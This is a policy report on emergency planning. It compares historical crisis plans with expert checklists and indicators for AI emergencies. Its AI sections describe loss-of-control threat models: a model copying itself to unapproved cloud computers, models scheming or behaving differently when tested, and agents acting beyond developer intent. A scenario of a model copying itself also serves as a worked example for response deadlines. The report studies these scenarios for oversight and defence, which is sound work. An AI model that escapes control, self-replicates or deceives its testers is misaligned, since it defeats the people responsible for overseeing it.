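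As a checklist, the playbook was incomplete. It gave most decisions to interagency committees, and few of those decisions had a firm deadline. If officials chose not to declare an emergency, the next step was to work out what would change their minds. The playbook had thresholds for starting a discussion but few triggers that required action, so officials could have followed it and still acted late.

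The outgoing administration did hand over the playbook. A former official interviewed in Knight (2020), *Obama team left pandemic playbook for Trump administration, officials confirm*, described simulated crises during the transition. The new team was briefed on the playbook in 2017, and the homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, was enthusiastic about it, according to The Week's *The White House ignored a literal 'pandemic playbook'*. In 2018 the new national security adviser, John Bolton, forced Bossert out and disbanded the directorate that kept the playbook. The holder of Bossert's post was to chair the pandemic exercise. Brookings' *How instability and high turnover on the Trump staff hindered the response* notes that Bolton replaced the post with a more junior one. A timeline by Just Security lists many other senior officials from 2017 who had since resigned or been fired.

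The administration replied that it had better plans. According to Just Security, a council official told reporters in March 2020 that newer policies had replaced the playbook. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Kayleigh McEnany* that May, McEnany called the playbook a "thin packet of paper" and held up two replacements, a 2018 crisis action plan and a report on Crimson Contagion, a 2019 pandemic exercise. She said the administration had learned from the exercise to run the response from the White House, under the vice president. She also said President Trump had merged the council's experts on biological threats into a single directorate in 2018 and kept the same number of them.

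The administration was right that it had other plans, and the merger was less drastic than some critics claimed. But the playbook was meant to complement an earlier version of the crisis action plan, so a new version didn't make it redundant. The Crimson Contagion report usefully described shortcomings but didn't tell officials who should do what. When reporters asked whether the newer plans called for early testing or more protective equipment, McEnany didn't answer directly and listed the supplies the government had delivered.

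Nobody can know whether the playbook would have saved lives. It could have made officials ask about masks and testing in January, when there was still time to order more, but the early US test kits would still have been faulty.

### Britain's plan for the wrong pandemic

Britain's only national pandemic strategy dated from 2011. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), it assumed that half the population would fall ill with influenza and that 2.5 percent of those people would die if doctors had no effective treatment. That meant up to 837,500 deaths in a country of 67 million. The government aimed to "cope with" as many as 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks.

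The strategy was based on the assumption that nobody could stop such a virus from spreading, so it covered hospitals, mortuaries and public information but gave little attention to prevention. It called for healthy people to carry on as normal, relied on voluntary compliance and did not mention suppression, which means cutting infections so sharply that an epidemic shrinks. When ministers ordered a lockdown in March 2020, they were using a measure the government had never properly thought through. Britain also had no system it could quickly expand to test people, trace their contacts and isolate the infected.

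Officials could have noticed the gap earlier. Their risk assessments contained two scenarios for infectious disease, an influenza pandemic and a much smaller outbreak of something new, with nothing in between. Deirdre Hine had warned in a 2010 official review that people might mistake a single worst-case scenario for a prediction. Scotland's separate assessment mostly replaced the UK population figures with Scottish ones. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the failure to plan for prevention was a much bigger error than preparing for influenza instead of a coronavirus. His argument is persuasive because suppression could also help against a severe influenza virus, but he had been responsible for the strategy for more than a year before the pandemic.

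In October 2016 the British government held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. It showed that the country could not yet cope with the "extreme demands" of a severe pandemic, according to The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*. By June 2020 the government had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations that followed, the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* reports. *Lloyd*, an article by Peters for a local government magazine, reports evidence that Whitehall had kept the lessons secret from local councils, which run social care. One useful result of the exercise was an emergency bill for influenza that officials drafted afterwards. It became the basis of the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within days in March 2020.

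In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chair's Statement* (2024), Heather Hallett concluded that the government had neither applied nor adapted its pandemic strategy, and had finally abandoned it. She recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with published results, and outside experts to challenge official thinking. Her report also called for planning across a range of scenarios. For AI, this would mean checking whether each entry on a list still makes sense in several different emergencies. An entry that assumes a cooperative developer, for example, would fail if thieves had stolen the model.

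### Two signals that misled people

In 2009 WHO ranked the threat from a new influenza virus in six phases, based on how far it had spread. Phase 5 required sustained outbreaks in at least two countries in one region of the world, and phase 6 also required a sustained outbreak in another region. Swine flu met that condition, and WHO declared phase 6 on 11 June 2009, although most patients had a mild illness.

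The declaration was expensive because several European governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6. France ordered 94 million doses, used only a small share and cancelled 50 million. An independent committee that reviewed WHO's response in 2011 found the phases needlessly complex and criticised the lack of a consistent measure of severity. It found no evidence for the popular accusation that drug companies had influenced the decision.

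Measuring severity would not have easily solved the problem, because early reports from Mexico made the virus look much deadlier than it was. A trigger based on them might have caused an even stronger reaction in April. The contracts were easier to fix. Hine's review recommended that Britain negotiate break clauses, which would let it cancel orders as it learned more. In 2013 WHO separated its global phases from national decisions and advised countries to assess their own risks. An AI trigger based on how many people use a model would have the same weakness as the old phases, because it could respond to a popular but harmless model and miss a dangerous one with few users.

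The US terror alert level hardly changed. The system, introduced in 2002, had five colours from green to red, but the government never lowered the alert to green or blue, the two lowest levels. From August 2006 until the system ended in 2011, the alert stayed at yellow for the country and orange for air travel. Federal agencies had measures to take at each level, but the government told the public only to be more vigilant. A task force reported in 2009 that the system worked reasonably well for institutions but that much of the public had become indifferent to it.

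Officials had little reason to lower the alert level, because they would take the blame if an attack followed. The replacement system dealt with this by giving each alert an expiry date, details of the threat and advice on what to do. The new threshold for issuing an alert turned out to be so high that the government issued none for more than four years, and in December 2015 it added a lower category for general warnings.

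### What separates the cases

The table compares the five plans. The two signals differ from the plans because they warned people of a danger without giving most of them anything to do.

| Plan | Owner in office | Practice beforehand | Legal power | Fit to the threat | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War Book, 1914 | Yes | Naval test mobilisation | Orders already drafted | Good for the first days | Followed closely |
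| "Break the Glass", 2008 | Yes, including its authors | None | Missing until October | Good, with several options | Used in part |
| Taiwan, 2020 | Yes | The SARS outbreak | In place since 2004 | Close | Used and extended |
| White House playbook, 2020 | Moved to another office | Exercises, but many participants had left | Mostly in place | Good | Set aside |
| British strategy, 2020 | Yes | Cygnus, with most lessons not acted on | Emergency bill in draft | Poor | Abandoned |

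A plan seems to need an owner in office who knows it well and wants to use it, but having one is not enough. Every plan that officials used had such an owner. Britain's health department also owned its strategy, but had owned it for so long that few people questioned it. An owner should therefore have to defend the plan regularly to people who had no part in writing it.

Elections can remove the person responsible for a plan. Maurice Hankey, secretary of the committee behind the War Book, stayed in his post from 1912 to 1938 through changes of government. The Treasury's memo was six months old when the same administration needed it. Taiwan's president won re-election nine days before her government activated the command centre, and her vice president, an epidemiologist, had been health minister during SARS. In the United States, the playbook passed to political opponents of the people who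 wrote it. A permanent official could be responsible for an AI checklist and rehearse it with new ministers in their first weeks, before an emergency occurs.

These cases are weak evidence for any general rule. Historians and journalists picked them because they are famous, and their outcomes are already known. Inquiries usually follow disasters, so we know much more about the faults of failed plans than about similar faults in plans that worked. Swagel and the former White House officials also had reputations to protect. There are only five plans and four possible explanations, several of which occur together, so nobody can work out how much each explanation mattered. The two Treasury episodes are more informative because they involved the same people but different legal powers. A better study would take every emergency plan that one government had in force during a decade, including the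 routine ones, and record which ones officials opened in an emergency.

### Fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argued that many disaster plans are "fantasy documents". Organisations write them for events they have little experience of and little hope of controlling. The plans may not work, but they reassure regulators and the public that somebody is in charge, which makes it easier for the organisations to carry on with a dangerous activity.

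One of Clarke's examples is the plan for oil spills in Alaska. The companies responsible had promised that equipment would reach a large spill within about five hours. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, their barge was out of service, and the equipment took more than twice as long to arrive. Clarke also describes how planners make an unfamiliar disaster look manageable by comparing it to something familiar. For instance, the owners of a nuclear power station on Long Island treated an evacuation after an accident as if it would resemble ordinary heavy traffic, although frightened people might behave very differently from commuters.

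Britain's influenza strategy fits this argument fairly well. Before 2020 many people believed that the country was among the best prepared in the world, and having a strategy encouraged that belief. The War Book fits badly because it was secret, so it could not have reassured the public. AI plans are at high risk of becoming fantasy documents, since nobody has handled a large AI emergency and planners rely on comparisons with pandemics and cyberattacks. A company or government could also cite such a plan to justify releasing a risky model.

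Defenders of planning reply that the process is valuable even when the plan turns out to be wrong, because people who plan together learn whom to call and what other agencies can do. Pope, whose influenza playbook did not fit Ebola, listed bringing leaders together early and often as her first lesson, according to the One Health Commission. The Treasury's memo also supports this reply. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve exchanged drafts of it, and Kashkari, who helped write it, ran the rescue fund in the fund's first months.

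Only the people who took part gain this benefit, and it lasts only as long as they stay. American officials lost much of it through turnover, and English councils could not learn from Cygnus if nobody told them the results. The reply also doesn't excuse a false promise to the public. One way to tell a useful plan from a fantasy is to check whether the government did anything differently because of it, such as drafting an order, buying equipment or changing a law. If it didn't, the plan probably exists for show.

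### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

Having legal powers ready lets a government carry out a plan faster, but governments are often slow to give those powers up. Britain restricted pub opening hours during the First World War to keep munitions workers sober, and pubs in England and Wales could not stay open through the afternoon until 1988. The government introduced identity cards in 1939, and police were still demanding them in 1950, when the motorist Clarence Willcock refused to show his. The judges who heard his appeal criticised the police for using a wartime law in peacetime, and the government abolished the cards in 1952.

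Expiry dates are the usual remedy for emergency powers that outlast a crisis, but they do little if the official who holds the powers can renew them alone. In the 1970s a US Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933. Congress responded with a law that ends an emergency after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades. A US public health emergency lasts 90 days unless the health secretary extends it, and the one for Covid-19 lasted more than three years.

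The law can make emergency powers harder to renew over time. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed that a legislature approve an emergency by a simple majority at first, then by 60 percent, 70 percent and finally 80 percent, so that a small minority could eventually end it. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which a state of emergency lasts 21 days, the National Assembly can extend it once by a majority, and any later extension needs 60 percent. But during the pandemic, the government declared a "state of disaster" under a different law, which let a minister renew it month by month, and kept it in force for over two years. Strict rules for ending an emergency may encourage governments to use a looser law instead.

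Strict rules can also end a measure too early. A minority in the legislature could block an extension while the danger continues, and a hostile group could wait for the expiry date. A stand-down rule for AI could reduce both risks by combining a date with a condition. An order to suspend a model might end after 30 days unless the legislature extends it, or sooner if independent testers confirm that the developer has fixed the fault. The rule should also cover what the government acquired while the order was in force, such as access to a company's computers or copies of users' data.

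Even then, a government may try to make the powers permanent. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and its parliament extended it six times. The emergency ended two years later, just after parliament wrote versions of several of the emergency powers into ordinary law. An expiry date could not prevent that, but it forced the government to argue for those powers in public and win a vote.

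## Checklists and plans that experts have drawn up for AI emergencies

Specialists who plan for AI emergencies have to rely on imagined scenarios, older crises and their own judgement. Their lists have many cheap preparations in common, such as naming a lead agency and giving company employees someone to call. The specialists agree much less on what should trigger an emergency response and who should lead it.

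### From a warning to a decision

In 2024 Wasil and colleagues looked for gaps in the US government's readiness. They wrote three scenarios, covering loss of control, the theft of a model and biological misuse. For each, they asked whether officials would detect the threat, pass the warning to someone senior and respond in time.

They found a weakness at every stage. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report the results of safety tests. But a developer that noticed a dangerous ability in a model during training, outside a formal test, would not have had to report it. If an employee warned a government staffer, the staffer might not know whom to tell. A senior official might then dismiss the warning, because skill at AI research sounds less dangerous than skill at making weapons.

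Many of the proposed remedies are cheap. Officials would interview researchers at the three to five leading developers, perhaps every month, and an existing hotline would get staff who can recognise an AI emergency. A new office would write plans containing flowcharts and phone numbers, and alert the president's security advisers. Others are more intrusive, such as placing inspectors inside AI companies, as the US government does at nuclear power stations.

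Wasil and colleagues also list steps for the first 48 hours of the loss-of-control scenario: halting the model's development, securing its weights and bringing together AI and security experts. They speculate that the United States might then nationalise advanced AI development and seek a treaty with China. A checklist could include the 48-hour steps, but a president would not decide whether to nationalise an industry by following a list written years earlier.

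In a 2025 study for RAND, Somani and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks handle escalation differently and that there is no clear threshold for treating a loss of control as an emergency. Detection depends mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Models that anyone can download are even harder to monitor because users can modify them with little oversight.

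*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025) focuses on prevention. It recommends that organisations limit where they use an AI system, what resources it can reach and what it is permitted to do. It also calls for emergency plans that are easy to put into effect, but doesn't specify what they should contain. The table compares the three lists.

| | Wasil and colleagues | Somani and colleagues | Stix and colleagues |
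|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Interviews, a hotline and inspectors inside companies | A shared definition, standard tests and tracking of computing resources | Analysis of possible failures in each setting, and monitoring by people and AI |
| Escalation | An emergency office, and "red lines" that activate plans | Company protocols with regular exercises, and possibly compulsory reporting | Left open, including which minor events should count as warnings |
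| Coordination | Clear duties for each agency, and fast channels to other countries | Closer links between developers, AI institutes, departments and countries | Wide-reaching emergency plans |

Wasil and colleagues would send government staff into AI companies, while Somani and colleagues rely more on the companies to report problems and on employees to speak up if the companies don't. The second approach is easier to introduce but fails if a company hides a problem and its employees stay silent. Government staff on site would help in that case, but they would need a legal right to enter and enough expertise to understand what they saw.

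CNAS (2025) makes a similar three-part list for the United States: awareness of new risks, policymaking that can adapt to them, and readiness for incidents. It considers the Trump administration's AI Action Plan a good foundation but says the plan leaves open questions about who would have the authority to act. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, the Chinese experts Andrew Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan joined an international statement in September 2024 that urged governments to create institutions for AI emergency preparedness.

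### What counts as losing control

A government can't use "loss of control" as a trigger until it has defined the term. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found no common definition. In the International AI Safety Report, written by experts from many countries, the term implies that people have no clear way to regain control. Officials using that definition might not know they had an emergency until their attempts to stop the system had failed. A bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a broader definition that covers any system operating beyond the scope its designers intended, which might include a coding agent that edited the wrong file.

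Stix and colleagues fear that loose definitions will lead to "crying wolf" and make people sceptical of the whole danger. They propose three degrees of lost control, based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop:

- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but less economic damage than US officials require for a national-level event.
- A bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
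- A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

For a checklist, the important boundary is between a deviation and a bounded loss of control, because nobody could respond to the third degree. But economic damage is a lagging indicator, as capital was for American banks. A model that has just copied itself to one rented computer, for example, has done almost no damage yet. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know which deviations are early signs of something worse.

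The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators that could appear sooner. They include deception, manipulation of vulnerable users, and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. A checklist would still need to specify how much deception in what setting should trigger which action.

### Building a list from many scenarios

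A list based on three scenarios may not suit others, so Mengesha and colleagues adapted Robust Decision Making to test response capabilities against a much wider set of scenarios.

The team began with four classes of risk and chose three either-or questions, or axes, for each. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether somebody intends the harm, whether a few people or many have the AI system, and whether it acts without human approval. Three questions have eight possible combinations of answers, so four classes could produce 32 scenarios, but the planned grid has 28. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team chose the most severe.

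They then described each response capability as a function applied to a target. For example, "contain" applied to "deployment" means the ability to cut off a model that people are already using. This produced 65 capabilities.

For each capability in each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, which the team calls gates:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for it?
- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time?
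- Necessary: would the response fail without it?

The rater also scores each measure's effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. Separate scores matter because a measure such as shutting down a cloud company can work well and still do great harm.

Timing affects the answers, so raters go through the scenario moment by moment. At each point they ask whether the need has arisen, whether a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and whether the action could still reach its target. They rate the capability's effects at the first moment when all three answers are yes. A power to stop a model from leaving a company's computers may get a low score if officials would learn of the danger only after the model had left.

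Finally, a government chooses a decision rule that reflects its priorities. The team tried five:

| Rule | When a capability passes |
|---|---|
| No regret | The scenario calls for it, and it helps at least partly without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
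| No substitute | It helps at least partly, and the response fails without it |
| Worst case | It passes the "no substitute" test in a scenario that threatens human existence |

A capability's score under each rule is the share of scenarios in which it passes. The team weights every scenario equally, so nobody has to estimate probabilities. However, the ranking then depends on the mix of scenarios, and adding five more cyberattacks would move cyber capabilities up.

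### What the pilot found

The team rated only 13 of the 65 response capabilities and did all the rating itself, so the results mainly illustrate the method. Filling in the whole grid once would take 1,820 assessments, and a trustworthy version would need several experts for each.

Institutional mobilisation (getting the right public bodies to work on the crisis) and joint international action ranked near the top under most rules. If a larger study confirms this, governments could start with coordination before they agree on how cautious to be. The exception was the "decisive only" rule, which suggests that coordination helps in almost any crisis but rarely ends one. Under that rule, institutional mobilisation passed in just 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a deployed model passed in 32 percent, the highest share.

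The agreement between the five rules is weaker evidence than it seems, because all five use the same ratings and four of them accept a capability that helps only partly. The ranking changed when the team required more than partial help. A government that cares most about stopping a disaster could therefore reasonably choose a different list from one that wants to be useful in as many situations as possible.

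Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, while the biological ones needed few. If this is right, partial preparation may achieve very little. Even if a government has all 12 and each works 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them work is 28 percent. But the finding depends on the team's judgement that nothing else could replace a missing capability, and officials under pressure may find substitutes that the raters didn't think of.

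The team also estimated that in 62 percent of the pairings of a capability with a loss-of-control scenario, the government would need the capability but could not put it together in time. The share was 57 percent for concentration of power, 38 percent for biological misuse and 36 percent for cyberattacks. This suggests preparing for loss of control first.

The team deliberately left triggers out of the method. A government can use the method to work out that it needs the power to suspend a model, but not what evidence should lead an official to use that power.

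### A model copies itself to rented computers

The table shows one possible way to fill in the eight parts of a checklist entry for the self-copying model that Mengesha and colleagues imagined. The deadlines are invented.

| Part | Draft entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | An unreleased model is on computers that its developer did not approve |
| Standard of evidence | One credible report for a call to the cloud company; the developer's logs and the cloud company's confirmation for a compulsory order |
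| Decision | Suspend the rented account and preserve its data and logs |
| Owner | The duty director of the national cybersecurity agency, or the deputy if the director does not answer |
| Legal power | A law that lets the director order a computing company to suspend a customer, with review by a judge within three days |
| Deadline | One hour for the call, four hours for the order |
| People to inform | The developer, other cloud companies, the AI institute, police, and officials in any country where the computers are |
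| Stand-down rule | Independent experts find no active copy for 14 days; the order ends after 30 days in any case unless a judge renews it |

The developer has the best chance of detecting the copy, because its security staff can watch for large transfers of data. The cloud company may notice only a new customer renting a lot of computing power. Neither can easily tell whether the model copied itself or an employee stole it. The draft condition covers both, since the first steps are the same and officials shouldn't spend the first hour arguing about the cause. An employee may also raise the alarm first. Wasil and colleagues recommend a hotline, but it would help only if its staff could reach the duty director at night.

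Experts disagree about who should be responsible for such an entry. Wasil and colleagues would create a new emergency office. In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) propose giving AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, a formal role in crises. Mengesha and colleagues want each government to choose a lead institution in advance for each type of crisis. They point out that Britain has not said who is responsible for working out what AI response capabilities its departments need.

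The draft gives the job to the cybersecurity agency, which already handles intrusions and knows the cloud companies. An AI institute would understand the model better. But these institutes often depend on developers for voluntary access, and companies might share less with a body that could shut them down. The institute can advise the agency without taking over the decision.

The fastest way to stop the copy is to ask the cloud company to suspend the account under its own terms of service. The government needs a legal power if the company refuses or wants protection from a lawsuit. Police could seek a warrant if the model had used a stolen account, but the case would be less clear if someone had rented the computers legally. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations, but only for events that threaten serious damage, and a model running quietly on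 a few machines might not qualify yet. A domestic order may also not apply to computers abroad, so the entry needs the name and phone number of an official in each country that hosts large data centres.

The deadlines are short because the problem may grow. If the number of copies doubled every four hours, one copy would become two after four hours, 64 after a day and 4,096 after 48 hours, the period that Wasil and colleagues allow for the first steps in their own scenario.

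### Plans that other people can see

Several organisations can each have a sensible plan and still fail together. For example, the developer might plan to ask the cloud company to suspend the account, while the cloud company plans to wait for a government order and the government plans to wait until the developer is certain. The model would keep running while each waited for another to act.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a Scenario Response Registry to find such problems early. A public authority would publish scenarios chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then file if-then plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and point out gaps and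 conflicts. Access to the plans could be restricted because they might reveal weaknesses to an attacker.

Companies have reasons to file vague plans, since precise promises limit their freedom and may help competitors. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or eligibility for government contracts. Companies could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger fired. These incentives might produce more detailed plans, but they could also encourage companies to choose triggers that almost never fire.

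Mengesha supports the proposal with experiments on climate cooperation, in which people contributed much less to preventing a disaster when they didn't know where the danger threshold was. The results help explain why companies might hesitate to restrain themselves. They are weaker evidence for the registry, because it would show what others intend to do but not where the danger begins. Mengesha also warns that organisations may file plans they can't carry out, that filing may create false confidence, and that companies or officials may gain control over which scenarios are chosen. Regular exercises would expose some of the plans that can't be carried out.

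Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments draft treaties before a crisis and keep them ready until there is enough political support. Each treaty would have a fixed scope and main duties, plus optional modules that negotiators could choose to fit the emergency. Governments would also agree on red lines, and crossing one would activate a specific protocol, such as one for sharing information about an AI-designed biological weapon. The domestic crisis powers that Wilkinson and colleagues propose would also start automatically.

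Their precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, a global agreement to reduce the use of hydrofluorocarbons, the gases in many refrigerators and air conditioners. A US-led draft had existed for years before countries were ready to accept it. This is good evidence that an early draft can save time once the politics change, but weaker evidence that one would help in an emergency, because the problem was slow-moving and countries had years to discuss the text informally.

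The paper also draws on interviews with crisis experts and on three case studies: the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and Covid-19. It concludes that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting cooperation when its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers equally, and trusted experts and institutions already exist. An AI emergency could easily hurt some powers more than others. If an American model damaged Chinese infrastructure, or the reverse, the two governments might blame each other instead of signing a treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore also recommend private channels between officials, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which could be useful even if the treaty were never signed.

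### How experts rank playbooks

Governments and companies can't do all this work at once. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked experts to compare 68 possible projects, including playbooks for AI security incidents. Fourteen people at a workshop were asked to rate how important the projects were, and seven others estimated the effort involved. The researchers counted existing projects with the same aim and calculated:

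cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing projects + 1))

Playbooks had the fourth-highest score for cost-effectiveness but came third in the published list, because the researchers had moved a higher-scoring project to the list of important work. On importance alone, playbooks scored 11.5, compared with about 35 to 47 for the top ten. The experts seem to have considered playbooks cheap and useful, but not one of the main ways to make AI secure.

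The exact positions are not very reliable. The researchers converted ratings of 1 to 5 into scores of –10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. If all 14 people rated a project, changing one rating from 4 to 5 would raise its average by more than six points, over half of the score that playbooks received. The result also depends on which existing projects the researchers counted, and they describe the work on incident response as both extensive and fragmented.

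Several authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests to AI developers and governments and could profit from some of the recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. The conflict of interest matters more for the high ranking of security-testing standards than for playbooks, which any agency could write for itself.

Gekker and colleagues recommend different playbooks for different roles. A hospital that uses a faulty model needs to know how to disconnect it, and the developer needs to know who is authorised to withdraw it from all customers or restore an earlier version. They also advise testing the playbooks in exercises before organisations adopt them widely.

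### Do the authors choose scenarios that suit them?

Sceptics can object, with some truth, that people who worry about extreme risks invent extreme scenarios and then find governments unprepared for them. Wasil and colleagues assume, among other things, that AI research could accelerate rapidly and that developers may be unable to control the goals of AI agents. They accept that some of the threats they describe would be much less likely if all their assumptions were false. Somani and colleagues study only loss of control, as do Stix and colleagues, so neither group could have found that another risk deserved the money more.

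Mengesha and colleagues reduce this bias by declaring their axes in advance, but they still chose the axes and the four classes of risk, and they preferred severe scenarios. They checked their scenarios against five possible futures published by the UK Government Office for Science. Every scenario was possible in at least two futures, but most did not fit "Slow Burn", a future with much less dramatic change. A government that expects slow progress therefore has less reason to accept the list.

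The agreement between the lists is also weaker evidence than it seems, because their authors read one another's work. Mengesha and colleagues took some of their functions from earlier plans, including those of Wasil and colleagues and of Chatham House. Stix and colleagues reviewed the work of both Wasil and colleagues and Somani and colleagues. An idea repeated across these lists therefore deserves less confidence than one that several groups reached separately.

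The planners' best reply is that planning for a scenario can be useful even if it never happens. A government that works out whom to call about a runaway model will also know whom to call if one is stolen. The Hugging Face break-in has made some of the assumptions harder to dismiss, because it showed that AI agents can already act in ways their developer did not intend.

The bias matters less for a phone list, a named lead agency and a yearly exercise, which are worth having even if the worst scenarios are very unlikely. Inspectors inside companies, automatic emergency powers and nationalisation are expensive or open to abuse, so governments should demand better evidence before adopting them. People who doubt the extreme risks could help provide it by writing some of the scenarios. These should include false alarms, such as a mistaken report that leads officials to switch off a model that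 hospitals depend on. If both the doubters and the proposers still found an item useful, its place on the list would no longer depend on the proposers' fears.

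## Which measurements of AI could serve as indicators

Most of the expert plans don't specify what evidence should start an emergency response. A useful indicator has to change before the harm occurs, and people outside the AI company need some way to check it. Researchers already measure AI in ways that could help, but few of these measurements meet both conditions.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It gives early warning because a developer needs the chips months before the model exists, which is one reason lawmakers have used it in legal thresholds. But developers rarely publish the figure, and outsiders can only guess that Anthropic's Claude Mythos took around 10²⁷ operations. The total supply of chips is easier to track. *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reports that new AI computing capacity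 worldwide is doubling every nine months (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

A government that tracks only compute will miss progress that comes from better methods. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic's research from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

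### The length of tasks that models complete

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, so a model with a four-hour horizon may finish the work in minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists time horizons for public models, but METR updates the page irregularly and skips some releases.

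The doubling time depends on the period and the tasks. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) put it at roughly seven months in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months, and METR (2026) calculated 89 days for the period since 2024. If the threshold is set at a quarter of the danger level, a doubling time of seven months gives 14 months of lead time, four months gives eight, and 89 days gives about six.

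METR's own estimate of the time horizon's doubling time since 2024 was 109 days until it revised its set of tasks in January 2026. The revision raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55 percent and cut those of two GPT-4 versions by 35 and 57 percent, although the models hadn't changed. If a government had set a trigger at four hours, a revision like GPT-5's could move an unchanged model from three hours to more than four and a half and start an unnecessary emergency response.

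Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. People had completed only five of the 31 long tasks in the January set under timed conditions, so METR estimated how long the others would take. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented METR's newest results and warned that these abilities are "getting harder to measure". The update added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. A long time horizon on software tasks is therefore poor evidence of good judgment.

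### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score. Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 when Anthropic released it in November 2026, five points above the previous high. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the increase equaled roughly four months of progress. Bogaart and colleagues call the jump notable but stress that it is a single data point.

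The index depends less on any one set of tasks than the time horizon does. When Epoch changed its statistical method in November, the scores of leading models moved by only about a point. The new method also gives probabilities, such as a 72 percent chance that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Governments could use these probabilities to set a checklist's standard of evidence, for example by requiring a 90 percent probability that a model has passed a given score.

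But nobody knows at what score a model becomes dangerous. A model could gain several points by improving at mathematics while its skill at hacking stayed the same. Epoch also usually has to wait for a public release before scoring a model, and by then the developer may have used it internally for months.

### Tests of hacking and biology

Hacking tests measure a specific danger. Epoch's researchers tested GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, by giving it published security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model used the fixes to build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not get the same result with Chrome.

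Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best downloadable model scores about as well on hacking as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. This gap is the closest thing to a measured lead time for any AI danger. When a closed model first shows a new hacking skill, a government can expect criminals to have a similar skill in about half a year, and can give hospitals and power companies a deadline for fixing their software. The warning time would be much shorter if someone stole the closed model.

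AI's growing skill at hacking has not clearly led to more harm. In October, Stewart (2026) highlighted Epoch data in *The Epoch Brief* showing that the number of cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5. Defenders may have kept up, criminals may be slow to adopt new tools, or victims may not report attacks. An official who had ordered emergency patching in the summer would have had little evidence that it had helped, even if the order was sensible.

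Scores on biology tests are a less reliable guide to danger. Fist and colleagues cite research in which AI models designed working viral genomes and beat human virologists at questions about faulty laboratory procedures. But in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks (Hong and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). A trial like this is much better evidence than an exam, but it takes so long that developers have replaced the models before anyone sees the results.

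Developers therefore have to use their judgment. In November 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. It was already treating an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, which concerns weapons that are not novel. No test score separates the two thresholds, so Anthropic has to decide what counts as novel, which tests are relevant and how much help is too much. Another company could reach the opposite conclusion from the same results. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance. If a government tied its own trigger to this threshold, Anthropic would decide when the trigger was met.

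### How much AI is speeding up its own development

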